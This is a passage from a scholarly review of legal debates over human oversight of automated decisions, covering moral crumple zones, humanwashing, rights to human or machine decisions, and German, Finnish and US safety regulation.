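Jones had argued earlier that treating people and machines as alternatives produces bad law. In Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", engineers automated the easy parts of a job to help the operator but left the operator with a harder one. By analogy, Jones describes an "irony of automation law", in which lawmakers add or remove a person to protect something and end up protecting it less well. Three of Jones's five cases concern removing the person.

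In 1893 the US Congress required railways to fit automatic couplers to their freight cars, because coupling them by hand injured so many workers. In 1894 one railway employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railways complied, one in 357 died and one in 19 was injured. Jones attributes the rise to Congress automating a task without considering how the workers dealt with the cars and with one another. However, the figures cover all accidents, not just coupling accidents, so busier lines or fuller reporting could also explain the rise. Railway companies began broader safety programmes in 1910, and deaths and injuries fell by 75% between 1920 and 1940. That fits Jones's argument that safety depended on the whole workplace, though this too is only a comparison over time.

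Red-light cameras are a similar case. They reduce the number of drivers who run red lights, but Jones cites growing evidence that they have made many junctions more dangerous, because drivers brake differently there and the cars behind hit them.

The third case, on government surveillance, is the most persuasive, because the line between human and machine itself weakened people's protection. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, and courts have often treated a search as beginning only when a person learns something. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the transfer of a container with a hidden beacon did not invade the recipient's privacy, but that agents invaded it when they later monitored the signal. By 2015 the National Security Agency was applying a similar distinction to communications. Under the definitions it used, data gathered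 electronically counted as "collected" only once it was processed into intelligible form. Software could therefore gather records on an enormous scale before the agency counted them as collected.

Some lawyers disputed that reading of the Fourth Amendment, and Jones described the question as unsettled. But the reading reverses the reasoning behind Article 22 of the GDPR. European lawmakers gave people more protection when no human was involved because they thought a machine's judgment was more dangerous, while the American reading gave people less because examination by a machine seemed harmless.

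In Jones's other two cases, lawmakers favoured the human. American regulators let political campaigns dial voters' mobile phones by hand without restriction, but banned automatic calls to those phones unless the voter had agreed. A volunteer could therefore ring an unwilling voter every evening, but a candidate who couldn't afford callers couldn't send that voter one recorded message. Jones would have had the regulators enforce the voter's choice for both kinds of call. The other case is the 1995 European right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which Jones thinks has done little against either human or machine error.

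Jones concedes that five selected cases may not represent a general trend. They show that adding or removing a person can backfire, but not how often it does.

### The designers and managers whom the rules leave out

Lawmakers who think of the machine and its human reviewer as separate will tend to write rules for the reviewer. In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) looked for this view in three EU policy papers from 2018 and 2019: the European Commission's AI strategy, its expert group's ethics guidelines, and a communication that repeated much of the guidelines.

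Koulu studied the grammar of these papers to see who did what. AI was often the subject of active verbs. For example, AI technologies "require data to improve their performance", where the Commission could have written that developers choose methods that need data. People appeared mainly as controllers of the machine or as individuals whose autonomy it threatened. Programmers, system architects and the organisations that buy the software were largely missing. Koulu concludes that the papers presented the risks as coming from the technology itself and implied that the operator closest to it would protect against them. The Commission's strategy discussed product liability and data protection but not competition law, which Koulu considers a powerful way to influence how companies develop AI.

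A study of a policy's wording can show what its writers overlooked, but not what legislators did afterwards. The AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on providers and deployers, so it does not leave these organisations out. Even the 2019 guidelines used the phrase "human in command" for people who decide whether, when and how to use a system. Koulu's criticism applies better to the Act's list of what an overseer must be able to do, because almost every item concerns someone at a screen and none concerns the manager who set the threshold.

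The same is true of the right to "human intervention" under Article 22, which does not specify which human must intervene. Regulators' guidelines require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and a loan officer may have both for one applicant. Only the manager can lower the threshold of 620 for everyone it wrongly excludes, and the woman has no right to the manager's attention.

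Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, argues that researchers have treated the overseer as one generic figure and so missed what oversight does for the organisation that arranges it. Goldenfein distinguishes laws that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as a "supply chain input". A loan officer who signs each refusal is a final decision-maker, and someone who monitors a fleet of delivery robots is a system operator. A contractor paid a few cents to check each image would seem to be a supply chain input. It would make little sense to ask the same of all three, because the loan officer can explain a refusal to the applicant, while the contractor may not know who will use the images or why.

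Goldenfein also suggests why oversight remains so popular even though studies of it have found poor results. Organisations can use it as a management tool, to balance efficiency against legal compliance and to distribute liability. A bank might therefore hire a reviewer partly so that the reviewer, rather than the bank, is held responsible for mistakes.

### People who only seem to decide, and people who only seem absent

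Sorting decisions by whether a person is present also gives organisations a reason to care about how things look. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate the question of whether a person can influence a case from the question of whether a person appears to. By influence they mean some meaningful discretion over the particular case, up to overriding the machine. Combining the two questions gives four possibilities:

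| | A person can influence the case | Nobody can influence the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a judge decides a lawsuit | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk can only announce the result |
| **No person seems to be involved** | "Faux automation": remote workers steer a "self-driving" delivery robot | "Full automation": a lottery picks the winners |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of the same thing, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. A person can also be a skeuomorph. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns a driver away because their insurance card is on a phone rather than on paper. The driver sees a human face and may plead, explain or get angry, but the clerk has no power to make an exception. The driver would do better to ask who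 wrote the rule, but is less likely to think of that because the clerk is there.

The opposite case is common in technology companies, which have often sold human work as software. In 2019 a firm called Kiwibot was testing food delivery robots at the University of California, Berkeley, while workers in Colombia sent the robots directions every five to ten seconds. In 2017 it emerged that Expensify, an app that was supposed to read receipts automatically, was paying online workers to type some of them in. Software can now read most receipts unaided, but hiding human work is harmful whatever the software can do. Expensify's customers could not object to strangers reading where they had eaten and slept, because they did not know it was happening. People may also blame software for hidden workers' mistakes, or never suspect the mistakes at all. In 2018 the Center for Public Integrity, a news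 organisation, found widespread errors in US Senate campaign finance records, which workers had introduced while preparing images of the documents for automatic processing.

According to Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, a gap between apparent and actual human involvement in a decision harms both the people affected and public debate. Someone who misunderstands who decided cannot contest the decision properly. And if voters believe that officials still judge benefit claims when the officials can only read out a result, voters will not discuss whether they want those claims automated.

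Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a process "quasi-automation" if it is automated except for a person who rubber-stamps its results. For example, software combines air passengers' booking records with other data, such as social media posts, and suggests whom the border police should search. Officers can in theory ignore a suggestion, but Wagner reports, from conversations with people who know the work, that they are very unlikely to do so. The EU's border agency has put the average time a guard has to assess a traveller at 12 seconds. The police also want officers to search the people the software picks, because skipping the unpromising cases would distort their measure of how often the software is right.

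According to Wagner, software at Facebook counted users' complaints and other signals to decide which posts a moderator saw. The moderator had a few seconds for each post, and other software checked the answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook employed moderators partly because machines could not yet do the work, and partly to give the impression that humans were making the decisions.

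Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Five resemble the tests that regulators use: too little time, training, support, information or authority. Another is that the person has to adapt to the system rather than the other way round. The most original is legal liability, because Wagner argues that the more of it an operator bears, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to take the blame. Liability can't be a sufficient sign by itself, since surgeons bear a lot of it and do not rubber-stamp operations, but it is a useful warning when the operator also has little control. Wagner also expects a genuine decision-maker to disagree with the machine regularly, but a good reviewer of very accurate software would seldom have reason to.

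Advertising can create a false impression without hiding anyone. When writers or companies use phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". They observe that being "in the loop" can mean being kept informed, normally without having to do anything, or being part of a control loop, where what you do changes what the machine does. A bank whose managers receive a monthly report could say that its staff are in the loop, and customers would probably take this to mean that someone checks their applications. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions, and whether there is any evidence for it.

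### Blame for the person nearest the failure

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The metaphor comes from the front of a modern car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, by shifting blame to the nearest operator.

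Partly automated cars are the clearest example. Studies cited by Wagner found that drivers need about 10 seconds to take back basic control from an automated system, and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. Crootof and colleagues recount that American safety investigators identified 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before impact, so that a human was formally driving when the car crashed. They warn that negligence law may encourage this design, because a last-second handover makes the driver more likely to bear the cost of the crash. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has found that judges tend to hold the person in the loop responsible rather than the robotic system.

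After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, because she had been looking down. But Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours, which people are known to do badly.

Wagner attributes such outcomes to an assumption of "binary liability", that either the human or the machine must be at fault. The same assumption applies to border police officers, who are personally liable for wrongful searches, while Wagner found no legal framework for holding the developers responsible for the software's errors. This also makes improvement less likely, because disciplining an officer does not change how the software selects passengers.

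Recent work on civil liability tries to separate the signature from the control. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents a comparison of Spanish and French law by Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who argues that courts should not treat an operator as being in control merely because they signed. Effective control has four conditions:

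- access to the relevant information;
- an understanding of how the system works;
- a real possibility of contradicting it; and
- the power to intervene.

A court must also ask whether the operator actually used that control. Suppose the bank's clerk confirmed the woman's refusal in ten seconds, with only the score on the screen. The clerk lacked the information, and probably the understanding, to judge the refusal, so on this view the clerk's signature is weak evidence of fault.

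Even if the review was inadequate, the woman would have to show that it caused her loss. She may be unable to prove that a careful officer would have approved her loan. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes apply the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for losing the chance of a better result. If careful officers catch 40% of wrongful refusals and the refusal cost her €1,000, a court might award her €400.

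The court would have to identify who controlled the conditions that mattered, because liability would not pass automatically from the clerk to the bank or the software's supplier. The evidence would point to the bank if it allowed ten seconds per case, or to the supplier if it knew the software misread payslips. An officer who had the payslips, an hour and full authority, and still didn't look, would be personally at fault. The employer might also have to pay, though the rules on employers' liability and evidence differ enough between Spain and France to produce different results.

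This is fairer to the clerk than blaming whoever signed, but the woman could be worse off. A signature is easy to find, but she would need the bank's internal records to show who controlled what. If several people each controlled a little, her claims against all of them might fail. Silva Urdaneta treats the ability to trace what happened as a matter of evidence rather than a condition of control, but a claimant's case may depend on it.

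### Why a line may still be needed

The difficulty of finding anyone to sue suggests an objection to the whole critique. A legal duty has to fall on someone, and people have to be able to tell when it applies. If the law gave the woman a right to be heard by "the sociotechnical system", she would not know whom to contact. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020), a companion article on legal decisions, explains that law gives a human decision-maker both the power to decide and the responsibility for deciding properly. Judges and officials use their discretion to fit general rules to individual cases, and the parties expect someone to have heard them. Koulu fears that human oversight could become an "empty procedural shell", but considers the human element it is supposed to preserve essential to legal decisions.

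Brennan-Marquez and colleagues exclude designers and programmers from their definition of a human in the loop. They agree that people construct all technical systems, but find that this makes it "difficult to draw meaningful lines". If the term covered anyone who had affected a system, every system would have a human in the loop, and the term couldn't be used to tell systems apart.

This objection shows that the law needs a clear line and someone to hold responsible, but not that the line has to run between humans and machines or that the responsible person has to be the reviewer. The GDPR already makes the bank, as controller, answerable for how it uses personal data, regardless of who or what made the decision. Colorado's duties apply when a score materially influences a decision, whether or not a person took part. That line is harder to apply than "solely automated", but "solely" has also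 turned out to be much less clear than it looks.

A different reply is that the causal distinction survives the critique. Under Baum and Laux's test, a person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them. The test gives two answers for the elevator only because there are two processes. One is the car's travel to the fourth floor, which needs no operator once somebody has pressed the button. The other is the passenger's trip, which doesn't happen unless the passenger decides to go. The same test separates the people behind the loan refusal. The manager who set the threshold was necessary for the bank's policy, but the refusals continue when the manager is on holiday. A loan officer at a gate is necessary for each decision made under that policy, so the refusals stop when the officer is away.

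The critics rarely deny this. Crootof and colleagues object to lawmakers who draw the boundary without thinking, which is a reason to draw it explicitly. Wilson and colleagues want people to ask what effect the human has, and asking that requires distinguishing a person who can change the result from one who can't. So step 3 of the critique does not by itself establish step 4. A label based on one person at one moment can be accurate about that moment, but it misleads when someone uses it to describe the whole process or as proof that the process is fair.

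The claim that humans are everywhere is also dangerous, because an organisation could use it as a defence. Suppose the bank told the woman that its refusal was not solely automated, since 40 engineers, analysts and managers had worked on the system. If that counted as human involvement, no decision would ever be solely automated, and Article 22 would protect nobody. Each of the 40 could also say, truthfully, that they had contributed only a little and had never heard of her.

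Crootof and colleagues instead conclude from the same facts that lawmakers could regulate each of these people. Their version of the critique adds duties for designers and managers without removing any protection from the applicant. To keep the bank from using the critique as an excuse, a court could require it to name the person involved and to say what that person could have changed, and when. The bank could not then rely on its 40 employees, because none of them could have changed the decision to refuse her once she had applied.

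## Why a person should decide, and when the law lets a machine decide alone

If a court makes the bank name the person involved in a refusal, it also has to know that person's role. An officer who is there to catch mistakes needs the power to change the result. One who is there to explain the result has to understand it, but may not need the power to change it. If the bank only wants somebody to blame, that person needs no power over the result. Lawmakers who call for a human in the loop rarely say which role they mean.

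### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons to involve a person in automated decisions. They don't consider the list complete, and one person can serve several of these purposes at once.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrective: improve the result | A doctor adjusts the predicted risk of an operation because the patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds |
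| Resilience: limit the harm when the system fails | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory: give reasons | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary: show respect for the person affected | An official hears a claimant before stopping her benefit |
| Accountability: answer for the result | A doctor remains responsible for a diagnosis that software suggested |
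| Stand-in: show that something has been done | An agency appoints a reviewer after a scandal, and nobody asks what the reviewer does |
| Friction: slow the system down | A trader has to approve each trade that the software proposes |
| "Warm body": keep a job | A driver stays in a self-driving lorry because the union insisted |
| Interface: help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

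Michigan shows why an agency might want the first of these. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of unemployment fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they did not reply, it began taking their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, as were 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

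That person also slows the agency down. This friction may be useful in itself, but it can delay the correction of mistakes. Suppose software at a benefits office stops payments when it suspects fraud and restarts them when a missing payslip turns up. If an official must approve every change and has a two-week backlog, nobody loses their rent money until a person has looked at the case. But a claimant whose payslip has already cleared her waits another two weeks for money she is owed. The office could avoid this by requiring approval only for stopping payments. To do so, it would have to know that it wanted friction when stopping payments and speed when restarting them, a distinction missing from a general rule that "a human must be in the loop".

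An argument for one role can also hide an interest in another. A profession that wants to keep its jobs will usually argue that its members catch errors, and often they do. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the job-saving aim openly, because safer software might prevent the same errors without preserving the jobs. The importance of each role also varies with the decision. A defendant awaiting sentence has a good claim to the dignity of a human decision, but that concern doesn't apply to shooting down an incoming missile.

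### Dignity in Europe and America

If software made fewer mistakes than any official, there would be little need for a person to correct it. Arguments from dignity would still apply, because they concern how an organisation should treat the people it makes decisions about.

In the strong version of the dignity argument, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. The argument is that software decides using only a person's data, which the legal scholar Lee Bygrave called her "data shadow", and that this treats her as an object. In the weaker version, the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to her account or letting her contest the result. This version is easier to defend but supports a narrower right, since a human decision does nothing for her dignity if the official never reads what she wrote.

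*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces the difference between European and American law to two views of the computer. European lawmakers saw automated processing as a threat to the dignity of the people whose data it used, and gave those people a right to a human in the loop. American lawmakers encouraged full automation because they regarded computers as fair and objective. A loan officer who knows everyone in town is a safeguard on the European view and a likely source of prejudice on the American one. This history explains why the two systems differ but not which is right, because a loan officer can protect applicants or be prejudiced against them.

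The American law professor Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that human decisions are more dignified than machine decisions. A benefits claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might prefer a machine, just as some users preferred a therapy chatbot because they "don't feel judged". Huq also objects that "dignity" has too many meanings to justify a right unless someone first supplies a theory of it.

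One of Huq's own examples counts against the strong version. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane, partly because the law treated the passengers as objects. Only the defence minister could have given that order, so a human would have made the decision.

*What's in the Box?* (2021), a chapter on public administration, defends a version of the weaker argument that doesn't require a human decision-maker. In Denmark, a parent who looks after a seriously ill child at home can claim compensation for lost earnings. If the municipality refuses because the illness isn't serious enough, the parent needs to know which rule it applied, which facts it relied on, and why the illness falls outside the rule. A description of the software's calculations would be as useless to the parent as an account of a caseworker's brain activity. The chapter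 therefore proposes holding software to the same duty to give reasons as officials. Under its "administrative Turing test", an agency could use software only if people could not immediately tell its decisions from human ones.

This would protect the parent's ability to appeal, which is most of what the weaker argument requires. But a fluent explanation could pass the test without giving the real grounds for the refusal. Danish law requires the explanation to be truthful, so an agency would need another test to check that it is.

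### Judging one case on its merits

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) similarly objects that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from patterns in whole populations, whereas law has traditionally depended on careful evaluation of the individual.

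Suppose a benefits office cuts payments to people who miss three appointments. One claimant missed hers because she was looking after a neighbour's children after their mother was arrested. A model trained on past cases can only compare her with people whose records look like hers, but an official can see that her reason matters even though nobody listed it in advance.

Huq replies that people generalise too. The official's sense that this was a real emergency comes from experience of other emergencies. States also require seat belts and vaccinations based on statistics about whole populations, so it is hard to see why such evidence should be unacceptable for a prediction about bail.

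Huq accepts that individual evidence has a special value when the state punishes someone for a past act. For example, if a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time, its absent owner can guess that it is blue now, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen were red, only the friend's belief would be different. If courts punished people on evidence like the owner's guess, an innocent person could be punished just for belonging to a group with many offenders, and people would gain less by obeying the law. But most official uses of machine learning that Huq considered made predictions, and software can use individual evidence too.

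The claimant with the neighbour's children still supports Binns's argument, because the difficulty is recognising a new kind of reason, not a lack of data. But leaving room for such reasons makes decisions less consistent. *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2023) cites a study of the 15 most active judges in one US Social Security office. The share of disability claims they granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%, and the merits of their cases are unlikely to have differed that much.

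### Judgment by someone who could be in the dock

A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that other jurors could one day judge her too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this "role-reversibility" and see it as part of self-government. They argue that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that some judgments should stay with people even if machines become superior in every practical respect. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

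*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) gives the best reply, arguing that role-reversibility serves further aims, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. One such aim could be to restrain judges who would otherwise gain from harsh rules that never applied to them. Software doesn't gain from harsh rules, so it may not need the restraint. This reply is persuasive if role-reversibility is only a means to good judgment. It doesn't answer the view that citizens govern themselves partly by judging one another, because no machine could do that for them, however fair its verdicts.

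The argument also fits some institutions better than others. Jurors come from the same public as defendants, but a well-paid official who refuses a housing benefit claim is much less likely ever to need the benefit, and so can stand in the claimant's place only in theory.

Huq argues that nobody has a right to mercy, so the hope of receiving it can't justify a right to a human decision. That doesn't seem to follow, because a prisoner who has no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask for one, and asking is pointless if whoever receives the request can't grant it.

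### Huq's case against a general right

Huq considers decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, that the state makes in large numbers and with enough past data to train software. People design all such software, so a right to a human decision must mean a right to human judgment after the software has classified someone. Huq does not think that accuracy, dignity, the need for reasons or the wider effects of automation justify such a right in general.

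The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. She got help only when a conscientious official looked into her case. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should have an official do the same.

Huq answers that the official will also hear from people the software refused correctly. Huq calls them "Elizabeth Taylors". Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and 20 Catherines (people wrongly refused) and 200 Elizabeths appeal. If the reviewer grants 90% of the Catherines' appeals and 10% of the Elizabeths', the office corrects 18 mistakes and makes 20 new ones. The people who appeal are also likely to be those with more money, education or confidence rather than those with the best cases.

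Federal criminal sentencing is a larger example. From 2005 the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq uses the term "undue process" for an extra step that makes overall results worse. Such a step may also delay a better remedy. If the software regularly confuses people with similar names, correcting its data would help everyone, including those who never appeal.

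Huq accepts that a human decision can have benefits beyond the individual case. For example, requiring a person to approve each drone strike might limit the number of strikes. But a right that works only when individuals invoke it is an unreliable way to restrain a government, whereas regular audits would not depend on who complains.

Huq would still keep machines away from decisions that require ethical judgment, and from those for which there is too little data or no good measure of what the state wants to predict, such as a teacher's contribution. For other decisions, Huq thinks people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out to have the predicted outcome. Huq uses the word more broadly, for a system that doesn't rely on flawed training data, meets the industry's normal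 standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. Huq leaves most of the details to later work.

Such a right could have helped residents of Flint, Michigan. In 2018 the city gave in to local pressure and stopped using a very effective program for finding defective water pipes. It went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer.

A right to a well-calibrated system would do less for Catherine Taylor. A system can meet every standard and still be wrong about her, and Huq says the system's quality matters more than the mistake in her case. She already has evidence of that mistake, but she would need data on thousands of other people to show that the system was badly calibrated.

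Appeals might correct more mistakes than they create if the review were narrower. A plausible Elizabeth may well sway an official who reconsiders the whole claim, but she can't easily fake the answer to a clear-cut question, such as whether a criminal record belongs to the applicant. An office could offer that check while also auditing the software. It could also use successful appeals to find faults in the data, a use Huq accepts as possible.

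### A right to have the machine decide

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further than Huq. Lobel argues that where AI outperforms humans, people should be able to demand it and organisations should have a duty to use it. Lobel also argues that the law should prohibit human intervention in some circumstances, and criticises lawmakers for comparing machines with perfection rather than with the people who would otherwise do the work. The comparison with people would cover performance, the number of people served, how easily others can understand each decision and trace its failures, the prospects for improvement, and who is liable.

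The model is aviation, where aircraft at some heights may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Lobel presents this as an established rule for keeping humans out of the loop, but the pilots are on the loop, because they still watch the instruments from the cockpit and can take over. The autopilot also has a narrow task, holding a height that anyone can measure. A duty to automate bail decisions would be much harder to justify on that model, because people disagree about how to balance a defendant's liberty against the risk to others.

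Lobel's argument about lorries is stronger. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring a human driver in self-driving lorries. Supporters said it would protect both safety and jobs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. If a driver who can override the software makes a lorry more dangerous, as Lobel believes, then keeping one to save a job puts other road users at risk. Like Crootof and colleagues, Lobel wants lawmakers to deal with jobs separately, through measures such as retraining and social welfare.

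Lobel also cites an official figure that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes. That figure counts crashes in which the driver's error was the last failure in a chain of events, so it does not show that software would prevent 94% of them.

Defenders of dignity can reply that a machine's better results don't settle whether it should decide. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and treats this preference as a bias the law should help correct. Some patients may overestimate their doctors, but others may know the odds and still want a person to tell them whether to have an operation. Making those patients accept the machine's decision would override their choice about their own bodies. A passenger who insists on a human driver also imposes the risk on other people, so the case for a duty to automate is stronger for driving.

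Automation is better still when it gives people something they are already entitled to. Someone entitled to a clean criminal record, for example, gains nothing from waiting for an official to confirm it. Lobel cites Colleen Chien's proposal that the state clear eligible records automatically, so that people don't have to apply.

As a compromise, Coglianese proposes that courts accept automated decisions where they are more accurate and less biased than human ones, and recognise a right to "human empathy" instead of a right to a human decision. Agencies would then have to provide someone to listen to the people affected and help them. Automation could free staff for this work. American federal employees reportedly spend only 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

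But if the listener can do nothing, the claimant is in the same position as the driver pleading with a clerk who can only announce the result. A listener who could add a missing document to her file and have the software run again would help her more, even if that person could not make the decision.

### Germany's section 35a

Several countries already have laws that let software make official decisions with no person involved. In the EU, such laws can provide the legal authorisation that Article 22 of the GDPR requires, if they include suitable safeguards.

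Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, sets two requirements for a machine to decide alone. A specific legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a "margin of judgment". Discretion concerns what an authority does once the legal conditions are met. For example, if it "may" order an owner to demolish an illegal shed, it has to weigh whether it should. A margin of judgment concerns whether the conditions are met, in matters that courts review only to a limited extent, such as marking an examination.

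Fee notices for German public broadcasting are a typical example. Under *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, broadcasters may issue them entirely by software if the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. The fee is the same for every household, so a notice usually requires neither.

Barring machines from discretionary decisions meets much of Binns's concern, because officials still make the decisions in which an unforeseen reason could properly change the outcome. It also resembles Huq's rule that machines should not make ethical judgments. The two sides therefore disagree more about routine decisions under fixed rules than about sentencing or child protection.

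Even routine decisions can depend on facts the software doesn't have. When German authorities use automated procedures, they must consider relevant information that the person concerned provides and the procedure would miss. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, included both this duty and the state's own version of section 35a. If a broadcaster bills a woman for a flat she has left, she can say so, and the broadcaster can't ignore her because its form had no box for that information. She can also challenge the notice in court, in many cases after objecting to the broadcaster.

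The Act is weaker on reasons. When an authority uses automatic equipment to issue a decision, it may skip the usual hearing, and it may omit the reasons if the circumstances don't call for them. These exceptions make sense for a simple demand for payment. But *What's in the Box?* relies on reasons to protect people whether a person or a machine decides, and under the Act an authority may have less duty to give reasons because it used a machine.

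Germany has provisions parallel to section 35a for social benefits and tax, and *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Birner, 2023) examines them together with that section. They do not exclude discretion in the same words as section 35a. Software may issue a tax assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, such as the taxpayer having written something in the return's free-text field. A taxpayer who knows this can therefore get a human to look at the return before the decision, without having to appeal.

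### Finland's rules of 2023

Finland added general rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a decision if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. For example, an official could decide whether an applicant's illness counts as a disability, and software could then calculate the payment. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance. This requirement excludes any system that derives its criteria from past cases, including most of the machine learning that Huq had in mind.

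| | Germany, section 35a | Germany, tax assessments | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions software may make | Those that a specific provision allows, without discretion or a margin of judgment | Those that give no reason for an official to step in | Those that need no individual consideration, or none beyond what an official has already done |
| What the person affected can do | Supply facts the procedure missed; object where state or federal law allows it; go to court | Use the free-text field; object to the tax office; go to court | Ask for a free review, which software may not decide; go to court |

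In Finland, an authority generally can't automate a decision about someone unless that person can ask for a free review. A review isn't required when the decision gives the applicant everything they asked for and affects no one else. The authority must also tell people that it automated the decision, so they know no official has considered their case yet.

The Finnish approach only partly answers Huq's objection. Undeserving applicants can also ask for the free review, and officials will sometimes believe them. But under fixed rules, the reviewer mostly checks whether the authority had the right facts and applied the right rule. That leaves less room for new mistakes than predicting afresh whether someone will commit a crime.

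Governments can also make more decisions eligible for automation by rewriting the law. Suppose the law lets an office reduce a fee "in cases of hardship". If the legislature replaces that phrase with a 50% reduction for anyone who earns less than €1,200 a month, software can decide every application in seconds, and applicants no longer have to persuade an official that they are poor enough. But a man who earns €1,210 and has just paid for a funeral would get no reduction. An official reviewing his case could confirm that the software applied the rule correctly, but could no longer reduce his fee.

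## Rules for the whole system instead of the person in it

An official who reviews a refused fee reduction can't change the income limit, and usually can't change the software, the length of the queue or the facts on the screen, because other people at the agency or its supplier decide those. Some scholars therefore want the law to regulate what Crootof and colleagues call the "hybrid system": the software, the people who work with it and the organisation around them.

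### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers more often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" of adding a flexible person to fast, consistent software and expecting the strengths to add up and the weaknesses to cancel out. Crootof and colleagues point out that the weaknesses can add up instead, and the strengths cancel out. A loan officer may be slow enough to create a backlog and then too rushed by it to notice what is unusual about a case. Some failures also come from the connection between person and machine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took steps that uncovered the reactor core, which partly melted. But any crew would have had an instrument that showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument that measured whether water covered the core.

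The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Boeing had misled the regulator about this system, so the pilots' training materials contained too little about it. Boeing had also considered and rejected a warning light that would have told pilots when the system failed to activate. A rule that only required humans in the loop would not have prevented the crashes, because both planes already had two trained pilots in the cockpit.

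Teaching people to distrust the machine is not a reliable remedy, because the machine's design can make it dangerous to act on that distrust. The captain of the destroyer USS John McCain knew that its new navigation system was prone to errors, so he used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this mode switched off safeguards and let sailors transfer control of the ship without realising it. In August 2017 the destroyer hit another vessel and ten sailors died.

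### Trains, reactors and medical devices

American safety regulators have written rules for hybrid systems for decades. Crootof and colleagues describe three sets of these rules, which differ mainly in how much detail the regulator supplies.

| | Railways | Nuclear reactors | Some medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | Detailed regulations | General duties tied to a permit, with 563 pages of design guidance | A duty to test, with general guidance |
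| Design | Warnings in time to act; reasons for automatic actions; no more than seven colours on a display | A control room that reflects current research on how people work with machines | Controls that are "logical and intuitive to use" |
| Training and staffing | Training to reduce fatigue | Operator training, including for emergencies | User training as one way to reduce risk |
| Organisation | Fatigue plans and hazard logs | A programme for improving procedures and managing crises | Tests with the intended users, in realistic conditions |

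The railway rules cover systems that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers have to keep the driver "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, so that they don't lose track of events or rely too much on the machine. The medical device guidance is looser because nurses, patients and ambulance crews use devices in very different places. Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider whether a room will be too dark to read the display or too noisy to hear the device.

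Perhaps the most useful idea for civilian decisions is a small item in the railway rules that requires companies to write down what they assume about human performance, in a form they can later compare with experience. A bank under a similar rule might have to record that it expects loan officers to catch 40% of wrongful refusals by spending ten minutes on each case. If they caught only 15%, the bank could no longer describe them as an effective safeguard.

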